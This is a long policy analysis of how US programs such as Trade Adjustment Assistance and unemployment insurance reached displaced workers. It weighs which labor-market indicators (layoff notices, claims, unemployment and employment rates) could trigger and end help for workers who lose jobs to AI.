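The pandemic tested the other half of an automatic system, which is getting the money out. Congress passed emergency unemployment benefits on March 27, 2020, with weekly supplements, extra weeks of UI and a new program for self-employed people. Nobody had to prove why they had lost their job. The Labor Department's inspector general later found that states took an average of more than five weeks to make their first payments under the program for the self-employed, and about seven weeks for the extra weeks of UI. The median TAA ruling in 2018 also took roughly seven weeks.

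The AI company Anthropic (2026) recommends using the unemployment rate as the main trigger for AI-related help. Its policy framework describes state unemployment insurance systems that were overwhelmed by claims and made billions of dollars in improper payments. The company wants states to modernize these systems before a shock.

Congress wrote the 2020 benefits in a hurry and states had to build them from scratch, so it isn't quite fair to blame a trigger for the delays. If the terms were already in law, states could program and test the changes in advance. Extra weeks of ordinary UI at the same weekly rate would be the easiest to prepare. New kinds of payment are harder. When TAA added wage insurance in 2003, 38 states reported at least some difficulty. One state's UI system would not issue checks to anyone it recorded as employed, including everyone who qualified for wage insurance. The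 Labor Department issued its formal guidance on August 6, the first day workers could apply.

### What faster help would cost

Leibenluft makes speed one of three principles for helping workers displaced by AI and warns against complex approval processes. Programs can follow that advice in several ways, each of which allows a different kind of mistake.

Under presumptive eligibility, workers qualify on simple evidence, without an investigation. Stettner proposed waiving investigations when employers document that they have moved jobs overseas. The 2015 rules already included a similar route for firms named by the International Trade Commission. That route accounted for 120 of the 801 certifications in fiscal year 2021 and covered about 13,500 workers.

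In the same year, the department denied petitions covering about 31,600 workers. TAA's budget came to roughly $5,900 per covered worker, so accepting all of those petitions without an investigation would have added perhaps $190 million, or 30 percent, to the budget. In return, 107,000 eligible workers would have had their answer about ten weeks sooner. The true cost would be higher, because more groups would file once they knew that nobody was checking.

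Tying help to the layoff notice would start the process before wages stop. At the 2021 median, a petition filed on the day of a 60-day WARN notice would be decided 23 days after the layoff, while automatic enrollment, as Dunn suggests, could be finished before it. States already have much of what they would need. They send Rapid Response teams to large layoffs to explain the available services, and 84 percent of new TAA participants in 2021 had received that help. If employers also had to send the state a list of names with the notice, the state wouldn't have to request one later. The risk of fraud is low because a real employer has to identify real workers. The main errors would be omissions, chiefly at small firms.

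A deadline for deciding petitions works only if missing it has a consequence, and TAA's 40-day limit had none. Congress could instead treat undecided petitions as approved on day 41, which would shift the burden of delay to the government. In a surge like the one in 2009, this would probably approve a large share of petitions without review. It could also encourage officials to issue hasty denials just before the deadline, so workers would still need a quick appeal.

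The last option is to pay first and check later. Suppose an AI program adds $200 a week to UI from the first week, then investigates each claim as slowly as TAA did in 2021. A worker whose claim failed at the median of 153 days would have received about $4,400 she wasn't entitled to. Since denials take longest, the workers who had to repay would usually have received the most. The government could forgive honest mistakes, which seems right for someone who really was laid off, but it would then bear the cost.

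Fraud sends money to people who never lost a job. The 2020 program for the self-employed initially let applicants certify their own eligibility with little proof of past work, and criminals filed claims using stolen identities. GAO later estimated that fraud took between $100 billion and $135 billion of pandemic unemployment benefits, more than a tenth of everything paid. Congress began requiring documents at the end of 2020.

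A sensible design would check identity and past earnings before the first payment and leave any question of cause until afterwards. States already hold wage records for most employees, so they can confirm within days that a person exists, worked for a particular firm and has stopped being paid. These checks prevent the most expensive fraud. The slow step in TAA was establishing why the job had gone, and a mistake about that costs far less.

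The table sets the stages of TAA's delay against an automatic trigger that adds benefits to UI.

| Stage | The wait under TAA | Effect of an automatic trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Layoff to petition | Up to a year before workers began to lose eligibility | Removes it, though each worker must still claim UI |
| Petition to ruling | Averages between 32 and 153 days | Removes it |
| Ruling to notice | 34 days in GAO's 2003 example | Removes most of it for people already drawing UI; leaves it for those who never claimed |
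| Notice to first service | Time to get an appointment, an assessment and a place on a course | Leaves it, and probably lengthens it when many people claim at once |
| First payment on new terms | Varied by state; wage insurance was especially hard to set up | Leaves it, but states can prepare if the terms are already in law |
| Job losses to published statistic | None | Adds the publication lag |
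| Published statistic to threshold | None | Adds a wait until the indicator has risen far enough, which may never happen |

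## Getting eligible workers to take up the help

Many workers the Labor Department certified for TAA never enrolled. Other workers lost jobs to imports at plants where nobody filed a petition, so the department never considered them. An automatic trigger would remove the need for a petition, but workers would still have to claim UI, and most people who might qualify for it don't apply.

### From lost jobs to training places

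Leibenluft notes that the China shock may have eliminated 2 million jobs, while TAA covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year from 2004 to 2006, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training.

The 2 million is a total over several years and the other two numbers are annual averages, which makes the gap look wider than it was. If the losses had come evenly over eight years, they would have averaged 250,000 a year, and TAA would have covered about half that number. But TAA also covered jobs lost to imports from other countries, which makes the gap look narrower. In the data supplement to *How Responsive is Trade Adjustment Assistance?*, Mexico accounted for 45 percent of the workers on petitions from 2003 to 2007 that named the country where production had moved, and China for 31 percent.

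Stettner cites a closer match from the think tank Demos, which found that trade eliminated 1.5 million jobs from 2002 to 2007 and that the department certified 1 million of them. On those figures, a third of the workers could not get help because the department had not certified their jobs.

More workers dropped out after certification. GAO's 2007 audit, *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, estimates that certifications covered 400,000 workers in fiscal years 2004 to 2006, and that about 125,000 entered training. The trainees equal 31 percent of the workers covered, though some must have been certified before fiscal year 2004.

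It is harder to say how many workers received any service at all, because the department counted the people who used each program, not the share of workers in each layoff who came forward. In fiscal year 2021, the program had 21,286 participants and 107,000 newly covered workers, which gives a rough estimate of 20 percent. The true share was probably higher, because some covered workers hadn't lost their jobs yet and others would have enrolled later.

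| Stage | Number | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs lost to the China shock | Up to 2 million | Early to mid-2000s, total |
| Jobs lost to all trade | 1.5 million | 2002–07, total |
| Of these, jobs certified for TAA | 1 million | 2002–07, total |
| Workers covered by new certifications | 400,000 | Fiscal years 2004–06, total |
| Workers entering training | 125,000 | Fiscal years 2004–06, total |
| Workers covered by new certifications | 107,000 | Fiscal year 2021 |
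| Participants using any TAA service | 21,286 | Fiscal year 2021 |
| Participants in training | About 10,900 | Fiscal year 2021 |

For another audit, *Trade Adjustment Assistance* (2006), GAO surveyed workers by telephone after five plant closures that the department had certified, which affected about 1,500 people in all. Depending on the plant, 72 to 100 percent of workers visited a job center, but only 9 to 39 percent entered training. Many visitors used services that are open to any jobseeker, so the first range doesn't measure TAA take-up. It shows that most displaced workers will go somewhere for help if someone has told them about it.

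### How little the money moved

Another way to measure TAA's reach is to check whether its spending rose in the places hit by imports. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) compared 722 local labor markets between 1990 and 2007 and estimated how much more government payments rose where Chinese imports grew by an extra $1,000 per worker.

| Type of payment | Increase per resident per year |
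|---|---|
| All payments to individuals | $57.73 |
| Medical benefits, mainly Medicare and Medicaid | $18.27 |
| Social Security retirement | $10.00 |
| Disability insurance | $8.40 |
| Income assistance, including food stamps | $7.20 |
| Education and training assistance | $3.71 |
| Unemployment benefits | $3.42 |
| TAA | $0.23 |

TAA payments grew by roughly 15 percent, more than any other category, but from a base of only about $2 per US resident in 2007. In dollar terms, disability insurance, which gives people little reason to return to work, grew 36 times as much. Several of the estimates are imprecise, including those for medical benefits and TAA, but the ranking isn't in much doubt. All the payments together fell far short of the loss in household wages, which Autor and colleagues put at $549 a year per working-age adult.

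The TAA figure has a known weakness because the researchers had TAA payments only by state and divided each state's total among its local areas in proportion to unemployment benefits. If a state spends $10 million on TAA and a furniture town has 40 percent of the state's certified workers but only 10 percent of its unemployment payments, this method assigns the town $1 million instead of $4 million. That makes TAA look less responsive to imports than it was.

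Kim and Pelc (2020), in *How responsive is Trade Adjustment Assistance?*, recalculated the estimate using the location of each petition and found TAA to be 1.7 to 3.3 times as responsive as the earlier figures implied. In their supplement, the gap between the two methods was statistically significant for levels of TAA spending but not for changes over a decade, the measure Autor and colleagues had used.

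Even at the top of that range, 23 cents would become only 76 cents, less than a tenth of the rise in disability payments. Kim and Pelc also found that TAA became much less responsive after the 1990s, just as Chinese imports surged. The areas where it responded least were more likely to shift toward Donald Trump in 2016.

### Why workers stayed away

The department approved a broadly similar share of petitions across local areas, according to the supplement to *How Responsive is Trade Adjustment Assistance?*. Differences in TAA's reach must therefore have come largely from how many people filed, and in some areas no one filed a petition between 1990 and 2007.

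Politicians may have influenced that. *Trade Competition and Worker Compensation*, also by Kim and Pelc, measures legislators' attitudes to TAA from their votes, floor speeches and bill sponsorships, and uses Chinese import competition to estimate how much help each district needed. Where the local representative spoke against the program, workers were less likely to petition for it and to receive it, especially in Republican districts, and more likely to turn to other support, such as medical benefits. In a working paper on the same question, Kim and Pelc describe disability payments as the fallback. They think people take their view of a complicated program from leaders they trust, so a legislator who calls TAA useless makes it less useful by discouraging workers from applying. This is the best available evidence for stigma, but a district that elects a critic of TAA may also have fewer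 unions and a less active state workforce agency, and it is hard to fully separate these influences.

Unions helped workers take up TAA by filing many petitions and then guiding members through the process. Leibenluft cites qualitative research on this role. *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) reports that union membership has fallen from about a third of the workforce in the 1950s to about a tenth, so unions now reach a smaller share of workers than when TAA began.

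A union couldn't always make up for a late ruling. The General Mills bakery plant near St. Louis had a union, but the department certified the closure several months after layoffs began. State officials then had trouble reaching workers who had already left, and these workers were significantly less likely to visit a job center than those at the other four plants in GAO's closure study. Attendance at information meetings was highest at the two plants that held them on company time.

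Hearing about the program once wasn't enough. At four of the five plants, fewer than half of the workers who visited a job center knew about the tax credit for health insurance, even though staff had described it at information sessions. Several workers said they might have applied if they had known. Some workers also didn't know about wage insurance. Brookings' *Displaced workers need more than what economists are suggesting* reports that notification letters were written in technical language and reached people who were often still in shock. One middle-aged man, whose employer had moved production to Mexico, sold all his belongings, including his classic cars, before he accepted that he had to go back to school.

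Someone in that state of mind is unlikely to meet a tight deadline. In GAO's 2007 survey, nearly three-quarters of states still reported trouble with the training deadline that Congress set in 2002. Officials in all four states that GAO visited said workers found it very confusing. Workers had to work out which of two time limits applied to them, and GAO suggested replacing both with a single one.

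Many workers didn't want full-time training, which was the main help TAA offered. Those who never visited a job center most often told GAO that they didn't need help finding a job, or that they needed a job right away and had no time to go. At the Weyerhaeuser paper mill in Washington State, more than half the workers were 55 or older. Only 5 percent of those older workers entered training, and almost 60 percent retired.

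The courses also discouraged people, because most took place in two-year colleges and many displaced workers had been out of school for decades. An apprenticeship or on-the-job training would have suited some of them better, but only about 1 percent of TAA recipients chose either in 2019. Stettner explains that anyone who took a paid training place lost the weekly allowance, because the rules no longer counted them as unemployed.

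Some of these refusals made sense. A worker who finds a good job in three weeks doesn't need a two-year course, and at three of the five plants at least 60 percent of workers had found jobs by the time of the survey. But at four of the five plants, most of those who had found work earned less than before. Some of them would have gained from wage insurance or a few weeks' advice, but a program that led with training gave them little reason to find out.

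Job centers also had reasons to limit their help. TAA gave states no separate money for case management, and the law barred them from using training funds for it. Local offices could enroll trade-affected workers in the general program for displaced workers, but officials in two states told GAO that this could hurt their results. Factory workers had often earned more than other jobseekers and were less likely to match their old pay, which made it harder for the offices to meet their targets.

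Massachusetts used $540,000 in emergency federal grants to pay for extra case managers for workers at the Sanmina-SCI circuit board plant near Boston, which had the highest training rate of the five plants. Evidence from one plant isn't enough to conclude that the case managers raised the rate, particularly since this plant was also one of the two that held meetings on company time.

AI layoffs may affect workers who are even harder to attract. In GAO's survey, better-paid workers were significantly less likely to visit a job center than lower-paid ones, and men were half as likely to go as women, after accounting for other factors. If AI displaces well-paid office staff, many may not see public job centers as meant for them.

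### Who claims unemployment insurance

The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in 2022 that almost 75 percent of potentially eligible unemployed people hadn't applied for benefits, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth. The center attributes this to confusion about the rules and to complicated applications. It also cites an analysis of 2026 data in which claims did not rise along with the unemployment rate.

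If the department certified two-thirds of jobs lost to trade under TAA and 31 percent of covered workers entered training, about one in five people who lost a job to trade entered training. If only a quarter of eligible people claim UI, a trigger that lengthens it can help at most one in four. The two benefits differ a great deal, and displaced workers probably claim UI more often than the average unemployed person, since a layoff is the clearest case for it. Even so, a designer shouldn't assume that automatic help will reach everyone it is meant for.

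UI also excludes many people. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance* reports an estimated 16.5 million self-employed people in 2025, including the independent contractors who do gig work. They usually have no employer paying the payroll tax that funds UI. New entrants have no earnings record. In 2024, about 1.2 million people left high school for the labor market and another 1.2 million completed bachelor's degrees. Part-time workers may have earned too little to qualify. A trigger that only lengthens existing claims would give none of these groups any benefits.

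When Congress extended unemployment benefits to self-employed and gig workers in 2020, the share of unemployed people receiving benefits rose to as much as 88 percent. Fraudulent claims must account for some of that increase. The rate was 90 percent in California but 25 percent in Florida. Florida's maximum benefit duration was short, so more than 20 percent of claimants there ran out of benefits during 2020, compared with 6 percent nationally.

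The difference between those two states matters for any federal trigger that runs through state systems. Even if the same threshold starts the same extension in both states on the same day, far fewer people will receive it in one than in the other.

The center points to a proposed jobseeker's allowance, a modest weekly payment for anyone looking for work who doesn't qualify for UI. This would cover the accounting graduate, but she would still have to apply because she has no former employer, and so no layoff notice or wage record to alert the state to her.

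### Bringing the claim to the worker

For people who did have an employer, the state could open the claim itself. When a layoff notice arrives, it could match the names to the quarterly wage records it already holds and calculate each person's weekly benefit. The worker would then only have to confirm that she is out of work and looking for a job, and say where to send the money.

That last confirmation is still needed because a wage record that stops doesn't show whether someone was laid off, retired, resigned or moved to another state. Quarterly wage reports also arrive too late to start a claim on their own, since a worker laid off in the first week of a quarter might not drop out of the records for months. It is better to start the process with the layoff notice and use the wage record to check it.

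There is little direct evidence on automatic enrollment for displaced workers, but evidence from the five closures suggests it would help. More workers came to meetings when they didn't have to give up their own time, and workers forgot benefits that staff had only described to them. An open claim with a dollar amount on it would be harder to overlook than a letter inviting people to an office.

It wouldn't help when the benefit is poor. At each plant, about half or more of the workers who knew about the health tax credit but didn't use it had other coverage or couldn't afford the insurance even with the credit. In Mississippi, a family plan cost about $1,000 a month. The credit paid 65 percent, so the worker had to pay the other $350 out of a maximum UI benefit of about $840.

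To contact eligible workers, states need their names. Stettner told Congress in 2021 that employers were encouraged but not required to give states a list of the workers they had laid off. He proposed requiring employers to provide phone numbers and email addresses, to be used only for outreach. This looks like the cheapest improvement available, because employers already have the information and waiting for it caused some of the delays in the 2000s.

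Once a state has a list of eligible workers to contact, someone still has to persuade them to take up the help. Stettner recommended grants to unions and other worker groups for peer outreach, arguing that a former colleague can persuade people who have had little contact with government programs or colleges. The 2009 law provided $1.4 million for this. The case for peer outreach rests on practitioners' accounts rather than a measured effect on enrollment.

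The Pennsylvania job center that served workers from a closed Lear carpet plant sorted them into three groups: those who wanted a job at once, those who wanted training and those who hadn't decided. The undecided group got workshops and assessments to help them choose. This approach suited many workers, since officials at four of the five sites said many came in with no particular plan. A trigger that opened claims automatically could send people to a center like this if it also funded the staff.

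Unions have helped run such programs. In the 1960s, some collective agreements set up automation funds, where labor, management and outside experts decided together how to support workers who had lost their jobs to automation. The fund at the meatpacker Armour & Company did poorly at first, then improved by combining relocation support with retraining and government aid, according to Leibenluft.

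Hertel-Fernandez wants to rebuild that role nationally. Under his plan, a worker who lost her job could choose between the state's UI fund and one run by a union or worker center. The union or worker center's fund would pay her benefits, look for job openings and arrange training. Payroll contributions and federal subsidies would finance these funds, and the state would transfer enough money to cover each person who chose one. He cites American history and countries with stronger labor movements as evidence that worker organizations are good at connecting people with benefits. In a poll by the Center for Shared AI Prosperity, which published the proposal, at least half of voters supported it after hearing arguments on both sides.

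The plan is attractive because an organization that wants members has a reason to find people who haven't claimed. But it would start from a membership of one worker in ten, and it adds a choice when people are least able to make one. The bank's laid-off call-center agent has probably never belonged to a union. Unless the state opened a claim for her by default, she would have to compare two funds before receiving anything from either.

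## Choosing indicators: what moved first in regions hit by past shocks

Even if a state opens claims automatically, it still has to decide when laid-off workers should get more than the usual 26 weeks of unemployment benefits. For that it needs an indicator that moves soon after jobs start to disappear. Most studies of the China shock measure changes over a year or a decade, so they can't show whether overtime fell before vacancies did. The evidence on which indicators moved first, month by month, comes from research on mass layoffs and recessions, which were sudden, whereas Chinese imports weakened industries over a decade.

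In studies using monthly data, layoff notices moved first, one to two months ahead of new UI claims, unemployment and employment. Employers also tend to cut hours, temporary staff and vacancies early, though most of the evidence for this comes from national data. Labor force participation, disability rolls, house prices and population changed over years. The indicators recovered in a different order. In the places most exposed to the China shock, the number of jobs eventually recovered, but the share of people in work had not recovered by 2019.

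### Layoff notices

Federal law requires employers with at least 100 workers to give a WARN notice when they close a site and 50 or more full-time workers lose their jobs. They must also give notice of a layoff at a site that stays open if it affects at least 500 workers, or 50 to 499 who make up at least a third of the site's workforce. An employer that gives less than 60 days' notice owes each worker pay and benefits for the missing days, with a few exceptions, such as a sudden change in business conditions.

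Krolikowski and Lunsford (2022), in *Advance Layoff Notices and Aggregate Job Loss*, gathered about 75,000 notices from 33 states, covering more than 8 million workers, and totaled them by state and month. They tested whether the notices helped predict other indicators after accounting for those indicators' own recent values. When notices in a state covered 1,000 more workers, new UI claims rose by about 270 the following month, and private employment growth was about 2,100 lower over the next two months.

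An extra 270 claims is a small change for a state that averages 10,000 a month. The employment effect is large compared with the average monthly gain of about 2,600. The effect is also twice the number of workers covered by the extra notices, presumably because firms that don't have to file were cutting jobs at the same time. The unemployment rate rose by only 0.005 percentage points, too little to notice in a published figure.

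In the 2008–09 recession, layoff notices rose sharply in October 2008. Layoffs in JOLTS, the Labor Department's monthly survey of employers, followed in December, and UI claims from mass layoffs followed in January 2009. Notices also peaked first, in December 2008, while the other two kept rising until April and May 2009. But the recession had begun in December 2007, so the notices gave early warning of the worst layoffs but not of the recession itself.

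Krolikowski and Lunsford calculate that the notices cover only about 1.5 percent of all private layoffs, even though firms with at least 100 workers employ between 60 and 67 percent of the workforce. Most layoffs are too small to require notice, and many employers don't file when they should. Krolikowski and Lunsford cite a 2003 GAO finding that the law covered about a quarter of mass layoffs and plant closings, and that employers gave notice for about a third of those, or roughly one in twelve overall.

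The low share of layoffs covered by advance notices doesn't matter much for a national indicator as long as it stays fairly constant, but it matters far more in a small area. Krolikowski and Lunsford dropped Idaho, Kentucky, Oklahoma, Utah and West Virginia from their analysis because those states had no notices in so many months. In large states, a single employer can distort the total. On January 1, 2003, for example, United Airlines filed two notices covering almost 20,000 workers in the Chicago area. Employers also don't have to carry out the layoffs they announce.

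The two-month lead depends on employers knowing about layoffs in advance. Before 2020, the typical notice gave about 60 days' warning, but the median fell to seven days in September 2001, after the terrorist attacks, and to about zero in March 2020, where it stayed until October. Layoffs caused by software should usually come with normal notice, because a company that replaces a department has to choose, buy and test the system first. A firm that loses its customers to an AI competitor and runs out of money would be the exception.

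A state that wants an earlier signal of layoffs should probably lengthen the notice period before requiring more firms to file. The Cleveland Fed found that state laws requiring notice for more layoffs had no discernible effect on how often workers received it. New York's law, which lengthened the notice period to 90 days, did give affected workers correspondingly more warning. A state that also required more firms to file would have to enforce the rule.

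### New claims and the unemployment rate

A worker can claim unemployment insurance (UI) as soon as her job ends, and the Labor Department publishes national and state counts of claims about a week after the week they cover. No other official measure of layoffs comes out as quickly. But the number of claims also depends on the share of laid-off workers who apply, which changes over the business cycle. That share rose during the 2008–09 recession, so claims would have overstated the increase in layoffs.

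Hernandez-Murillo and Krolikowski (2020), in *Layoffs during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, warned that processing delays, duplicate claims and fraud might be making initial claims less accurate. A trigger based on claims would still have switched on correctly in March 2020, when the increase was far too large to be an error. It would have been much less reliable for deciding when to switch off, because backlogs and fraudulent claims kept the numbers high.

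The unemployment rate reflects layoffs later than notices and UI claims do because it has a longer publication lag, the time between the period an indicator describes and its release. Suppose an employer files a notice on March 1 and lays off its workers on April 30. Researchers who compile notices can include it in their March count by mid-April. The first UI claims appear in official figures in mid-May. The household survey behind the unemployment rate asks about the week that includes the 12th of the month, so it first captures the layoff in May, and the state figure for May comes out in the second half of June. The notice is therefore public more than three months before the layoff can affect the state unemployment rate.

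The unemployment rate partly makes up for that delay because it includes people who never claim UI and isn't affected when employers forget to file a form. But it is an estimate, and a state's rate commonly moves by 0.1 points from one month to the next. Officials estimate county rates partly from UI claims, so a county where few people claim can appear to have lower unemployment than it does.

### Hours, temporary jobs and vacancies

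When sales fall, it is usually cheaper for an employer to cut overtime, send agency workers home and leave vacancies open than to dismiss permanent staff. In the 2001 and 2007–09 recessions, average factory hours and temporary employment began falling before total employment did, and economists have long treated factory hours as a leading indicator.

These indicators also produce false alarms. Temporary employment fell for more than two years from the spring of 2022, and job vacancies dropped from about 12 million to below 8 million. Yet unemployment rose by less than a percentage point, and no recession followed. A trigger tied to either indicator would have released help that few people needed. The regional evidence is limited. The official vacancy survey is too small to measure individual towns directly, and its results come out about two months late, according to Krolikowski and Lunsford.

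Hours worked would probably be a poor early indicator of AI job losses. A salaried claims handler doesn't lose overtime when software takes over half her files, so her hours stay the same until the insurer cuts her job. Vacancies are more promising because they are the only early indicator that would directly show the accounting graduate's problem. If firms stop recruiting trainees but dismiss nobody, there are no layoff notices and few new unemployment claims. A designer should therefore watch vacancies alongside layoffs, but the fall in vacancies after 2022 suggests that a drop in vacancies alone shouldn't trigger funding.

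### How unemployment can recover without employment

Suppose the car-parts plant is in a town with 20,000 people in the labor force, of whom 800 are already unemployed. The plant lays off 600 people. Two years later, 200 of them have found new jobs in the town, 150 have moved away, 150 have stopped looking for work and 100 are still searching. Nothing else has changed.

| | Before the layoff | Just after | Two years later |
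|---|---|---|---|
| Working-age population | 26,000 | 26,000 | 25,850 |
| Labor force | 20,000 | 20,000 | 19,700 |
| People with jobs | 19,200 | 18,600 | 18,800 |
| Unemployed people | 800 | 1,400 | 900 |
| Unemployment rate | 4.0% | 7.0% | 4.6% |
| Employment rate | 73.8% | 71.5% | 72.7% |

The unemployment rate has recovered about four-fifths of the way, while the town has regained only a third of the jobs. The employment rate, the share of working-age people who have jobs, is in between because the working-age population still includes the 150 people who stopped looking for work but not the 150 who moved away.

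In the early 1990s, the standard account among economists was that when a US state lost jobs, its unemployment rate rose at once and labor force participation dipped, and both returned to normal after about five to seven years. Most of the lost jobs didn't come back, but workers moved to states with more jobs. If workers still moved this way, a falling unemployment rate would be a reasonable signal to end help, since most of the people missing from the state's figures would be working elsewhere.

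Later research has weakened that account. *Regional Labor Market Adjustment in the United States*, by Dao, Furceri and Loungani, applied the same basic method to four decades of migration and population data. It found that people moved between states in response to job losses less than economists had thought, and that this response had been weakening since the early 1990s. The response was stronger in recessions than in normal times, so migration is least likely to absorb slow, local declines, such as those caused by imports.

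In *The Persistence of Local Joblessness*, Amior and Manning (2018) describe places that lose jobs year after year. Population falls too but always lags behind, so the employment rate stays low for as long as the decline continues. They argue that the local employment rate can serve as a single measure of how well off a place is.

Responses to mass layoffs changed in the same way. *Locate Your Nearest Exit* (Foote, Grosz and Stevens, 2019) measured how much of the fall in the local labor force after large layoffs came from people moving out, fewer people moving in, retirement, and enrollment in disability insurance. Together these four channels accounted for more than half of the fall over two decades, and moving out was the most important. During and after the Great Recession of 2007–09, however, a growing part of the fall came from people who left the labor force without using any of these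 channels.

### The China shock over two decades

A 2013 comparison of 722 local labor markets found that for every extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker, the share of working-age people with jobs fell by 0.77 percentage points over a decade. People who became unemployed accounted for 0.22 points of that fall, and people who left the labor force accounted for the other 0.55. A trigger based on unemployment would therefore have captured less than a third of the fall.

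The import surge leveled off around 2010, so later data can show whether the affected places recovered. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found that manufacturing employment, the overall employment rate and income per person were still lower in the more exposed places in 2019. It estimated that import competition had reduced manufacturing employment nationwide by the equivalent of 1.54 percent of the working-age population, which was 55 percent of the total decline.

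Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Places versus people*, linked payroll records from 43 states to census and tax data for 2000 to 2019. This let them follow individual workers and see whether those who lost factory jobs were the ones who filled the new jobs. To separate China's growth as an exporter from changes in American demand, they used China's sales to eight other rich countries. The table gives their estimates for a local labor market one standard deviation more exposed to Chinese imports than average. The job figures are changes since 2000 as a percentage of the 2000 working-age population, and the last row is in percentage points.

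| | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Employment rate | −1.4 | Slightly more than −1 |

By 2019 the exposed places had gained jobs overall relative to less exposed ones, but a smaller share of their residents worked because the population had grown faster than the number of jobs. Many of the new jobs went to people who had been under 18 in 2000 or had come from elsewhere, and college graduates accounted for more than 95 percent of the net increase. Health care, schools, shops and restaurants did most of the hiring, generally at lower pay than manufacturing. Former factory workers there were more likely than similar workers elsewhere to be out of work and less likely to have taken a job in another area.

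A trigger that ended help once the number of jobs recovered would therefore have stopped paying because other people had found work.

These estimates compare more exposed places with less exposed ones, so they leave out any harm or benefit that reached every place equally. Earlier studies and *Places versus people* both find a lasting fall in the employment rate, but they disagree about population. The earlier studies found that the shock had little effect on population, while *Places versus people* finds that the working-age population grew by between 3 and 5 percent more in the exposed places, depending on the controls.

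One early signal in population was a 1 to 2 percent fall in the number of 18-to-24-year-olds in exposed places during the first five or six years after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. The number then rebounded. Young adults can leave more easily than older workers who own homes.

The slow pace of the shock is the most difficult finding for anyone designing a trigger. Manufacturing job losses equaled 0.8 percent of the working-age population over ten years, or about 0.08 percent a year. A state's unemployment rate often moves by more than that in an ordinary month. A rule that waits for a sudden jump could have missed the China shock almost entirely, at least in a place with this level of exposure. Detecting such a slow decline requires comparing current conditions with those several years earlier, and choosing how far back to look is part of designing the trigger.

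### Disability, house prices and local revenue

People who leave the labor force often turn to disability benefits, but the rolls change slowly. Social Security disability insurance has a five-month waiting period before payments begin, and decisions on claims can take longer. In the 2013 comparison, an extra $1,000 of imports per worker raised the share of working-age adults on disability insurance by 0.076 percentage points over a decade. That is about a tenth of the fall in employment, so most people who stopped working did not show up on the disability rolls.

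Disability payments in the Appalachian coal counties fell during the boom of the 1970s and rose during the bust of the 1980s. In Britain, the pit closures of the 1980s and 1990s raised registered unemployment in the coalfields by much less than the number of jobs lost, because many former miners moved onto sickness benefits. A British trigger based on registered unemployment would have classified those areas as recovering.

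*Places versus people* cites research by the economists Leo Feler and Mine Senses, who found that import competition reduced local tax revenue and public services. Property values also fell in the exposed places, reducing the property taxes that pay for much of local government. These studies measure changes over years and don't establish when in the process property values began to fall.

In the Great Recession, house prices began falling in 2006 or early 2007, before employment did, because the housing collapse helped cause the recession. In a factory town the order would normally be reversed, with layoffs leading to forced sales and fewer buyers. Because their place in the order depends on the cause of the shock, house prices aren't much use for a trigger that is supposed to ignore the cause.

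### The indicators side by side

The publication lags below are approximate and are measured from the end of the period each figure covers. Where two lags appear, the shorter one is for the larger area.

| Indicator | When it moved | Publication lag | Smallest area covered | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layoff notices | One to two months before claims, unemployment and employment | Two weeks for a monthly total | One workplace | Small employers, most layoffs, hiring freezes |
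| Initial UI claims | As layoffs happened | One week | State; some states publish county counts | People who don't or can't claim |
| Hours | Before layoffs, in national recessions | One week nationally, three for states | Metropolitan area | Salaried staff, sudden closures |
| Temporary jobs | Before total employment, in national recessions | One week nationally, three for states | Larger metropolitan areas | Cuts to permanent staff |
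| Vacancies | Early in recessions, but also fell without one after 2022 | Up to two months | State | Conditions in individual towns |
| Unemployment rate | One to two months after layoff notices | One week nationally, three for states, about five for counties | County | People who stop looking or move away |
| Employment rate | Fell with layoffs; still low 19 years after the China shock began | One week nationally, three for states, most of a year for local surveys | County, from multi-year surveys in small places | Whether the same people found work |
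| Participation | Over months and years | As for the employment rate | As for the employment rate | Why people left |
| Disability claims | Over years | Weeks for national claims, most of a year for county rolls | County | Most people who leave the labor force |
| House prices | Over years after trade shocks; before job losses in 2006–08 | About two months | County or smaller, once a year | Renters, and the cause of the fall |
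| Population | Over years; young adults first | About nine months | County | Who left and who replaced them |

No indicator is both fast and complete for a small area. A layoff notice identifies one workplace almost immediately, but notices miss most layoffs. The employment rate captures nearly all the damage, but a reliable figure for a small county can require years of survey responses. A trigger therefore has to combine several indicators or use a larger area than the one that lost the jobs.

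### Starting help, ending it and measuring the damage

For a single large layoff, the layoff notice is the best trigger, since it usually identifies the workplace before the jobs end. Notices cover few layoffs, but that doesn't matter as long as the state has another way to help everyone else.

That other route should probably be the state unemployment rate, with initial claims as an earlier supplement. The unemployment rate is slow and understates a long decline, but it is hard to manipulate, covers people regardless of their employer's size and comes out every month. Claims would help most in a sudden shock, when waiting another month for the unemployment figures would be harmful. A brief rise in claims could start the extra weeks for newly laid-off workers. A false alarm would cost little because these workers would still have most of their regular UI left.

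Statewide totals of layoff notices are better suited to preparation. Krolikowski and Lunsford found that including them improved forecasts of the national unemployment rate from 2008 through 2019 when the forecasts looked more than two months ahead. That gives a state time to move staff into its UI office, but not to train the investigators that TAA needed.

Changes in hours, temporary jobs and vacancies could prompt officials to look more closely, but the false alarms after 2022 are a good reason not to let these indicators trigger funding. The remaining triggers could then miss the effects of AI if it mostly slows hiring. Tracking unemployment among people in their early twenties would be one way to detect a hiring slowdown, though the monthly samples for a single state are small.

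The employment rate is a better guide to when help should end than the unemployment rate, which can fall because people stop looking for work. It should cover only ages 25 to 54, because otherwise an aging population would lower it even if nobody lost a job. The total number of jobs is the worst of the three measures, because it recovered in places where the original workers had not.

But a program that waited for the employment rate to recover fully might never end. In exposed areas the gap was 1.4 points in 2010 and still more than 1 point in 2019, long after most of the workers displaced in the early 2000s had found jobs or retired. Extra weeks of UI would have done little by then. A designer could use the employment rate to keep help from ending too early, and also limit how long help can continue without a new decision. The rule should lean toward stopping late, because a few extra months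 of payments cost money, but stopping too soon can leave someone halfway through a course with no income.

Disability rolls, house prices, tax revenue and population move too late to trigger weekly payments to workers who lose their jobs. By the time these indicators have clearly moved, the workers have been out of their jobs for years. The indicators are still useful for deciding which places need help with schools, public services or new employers.

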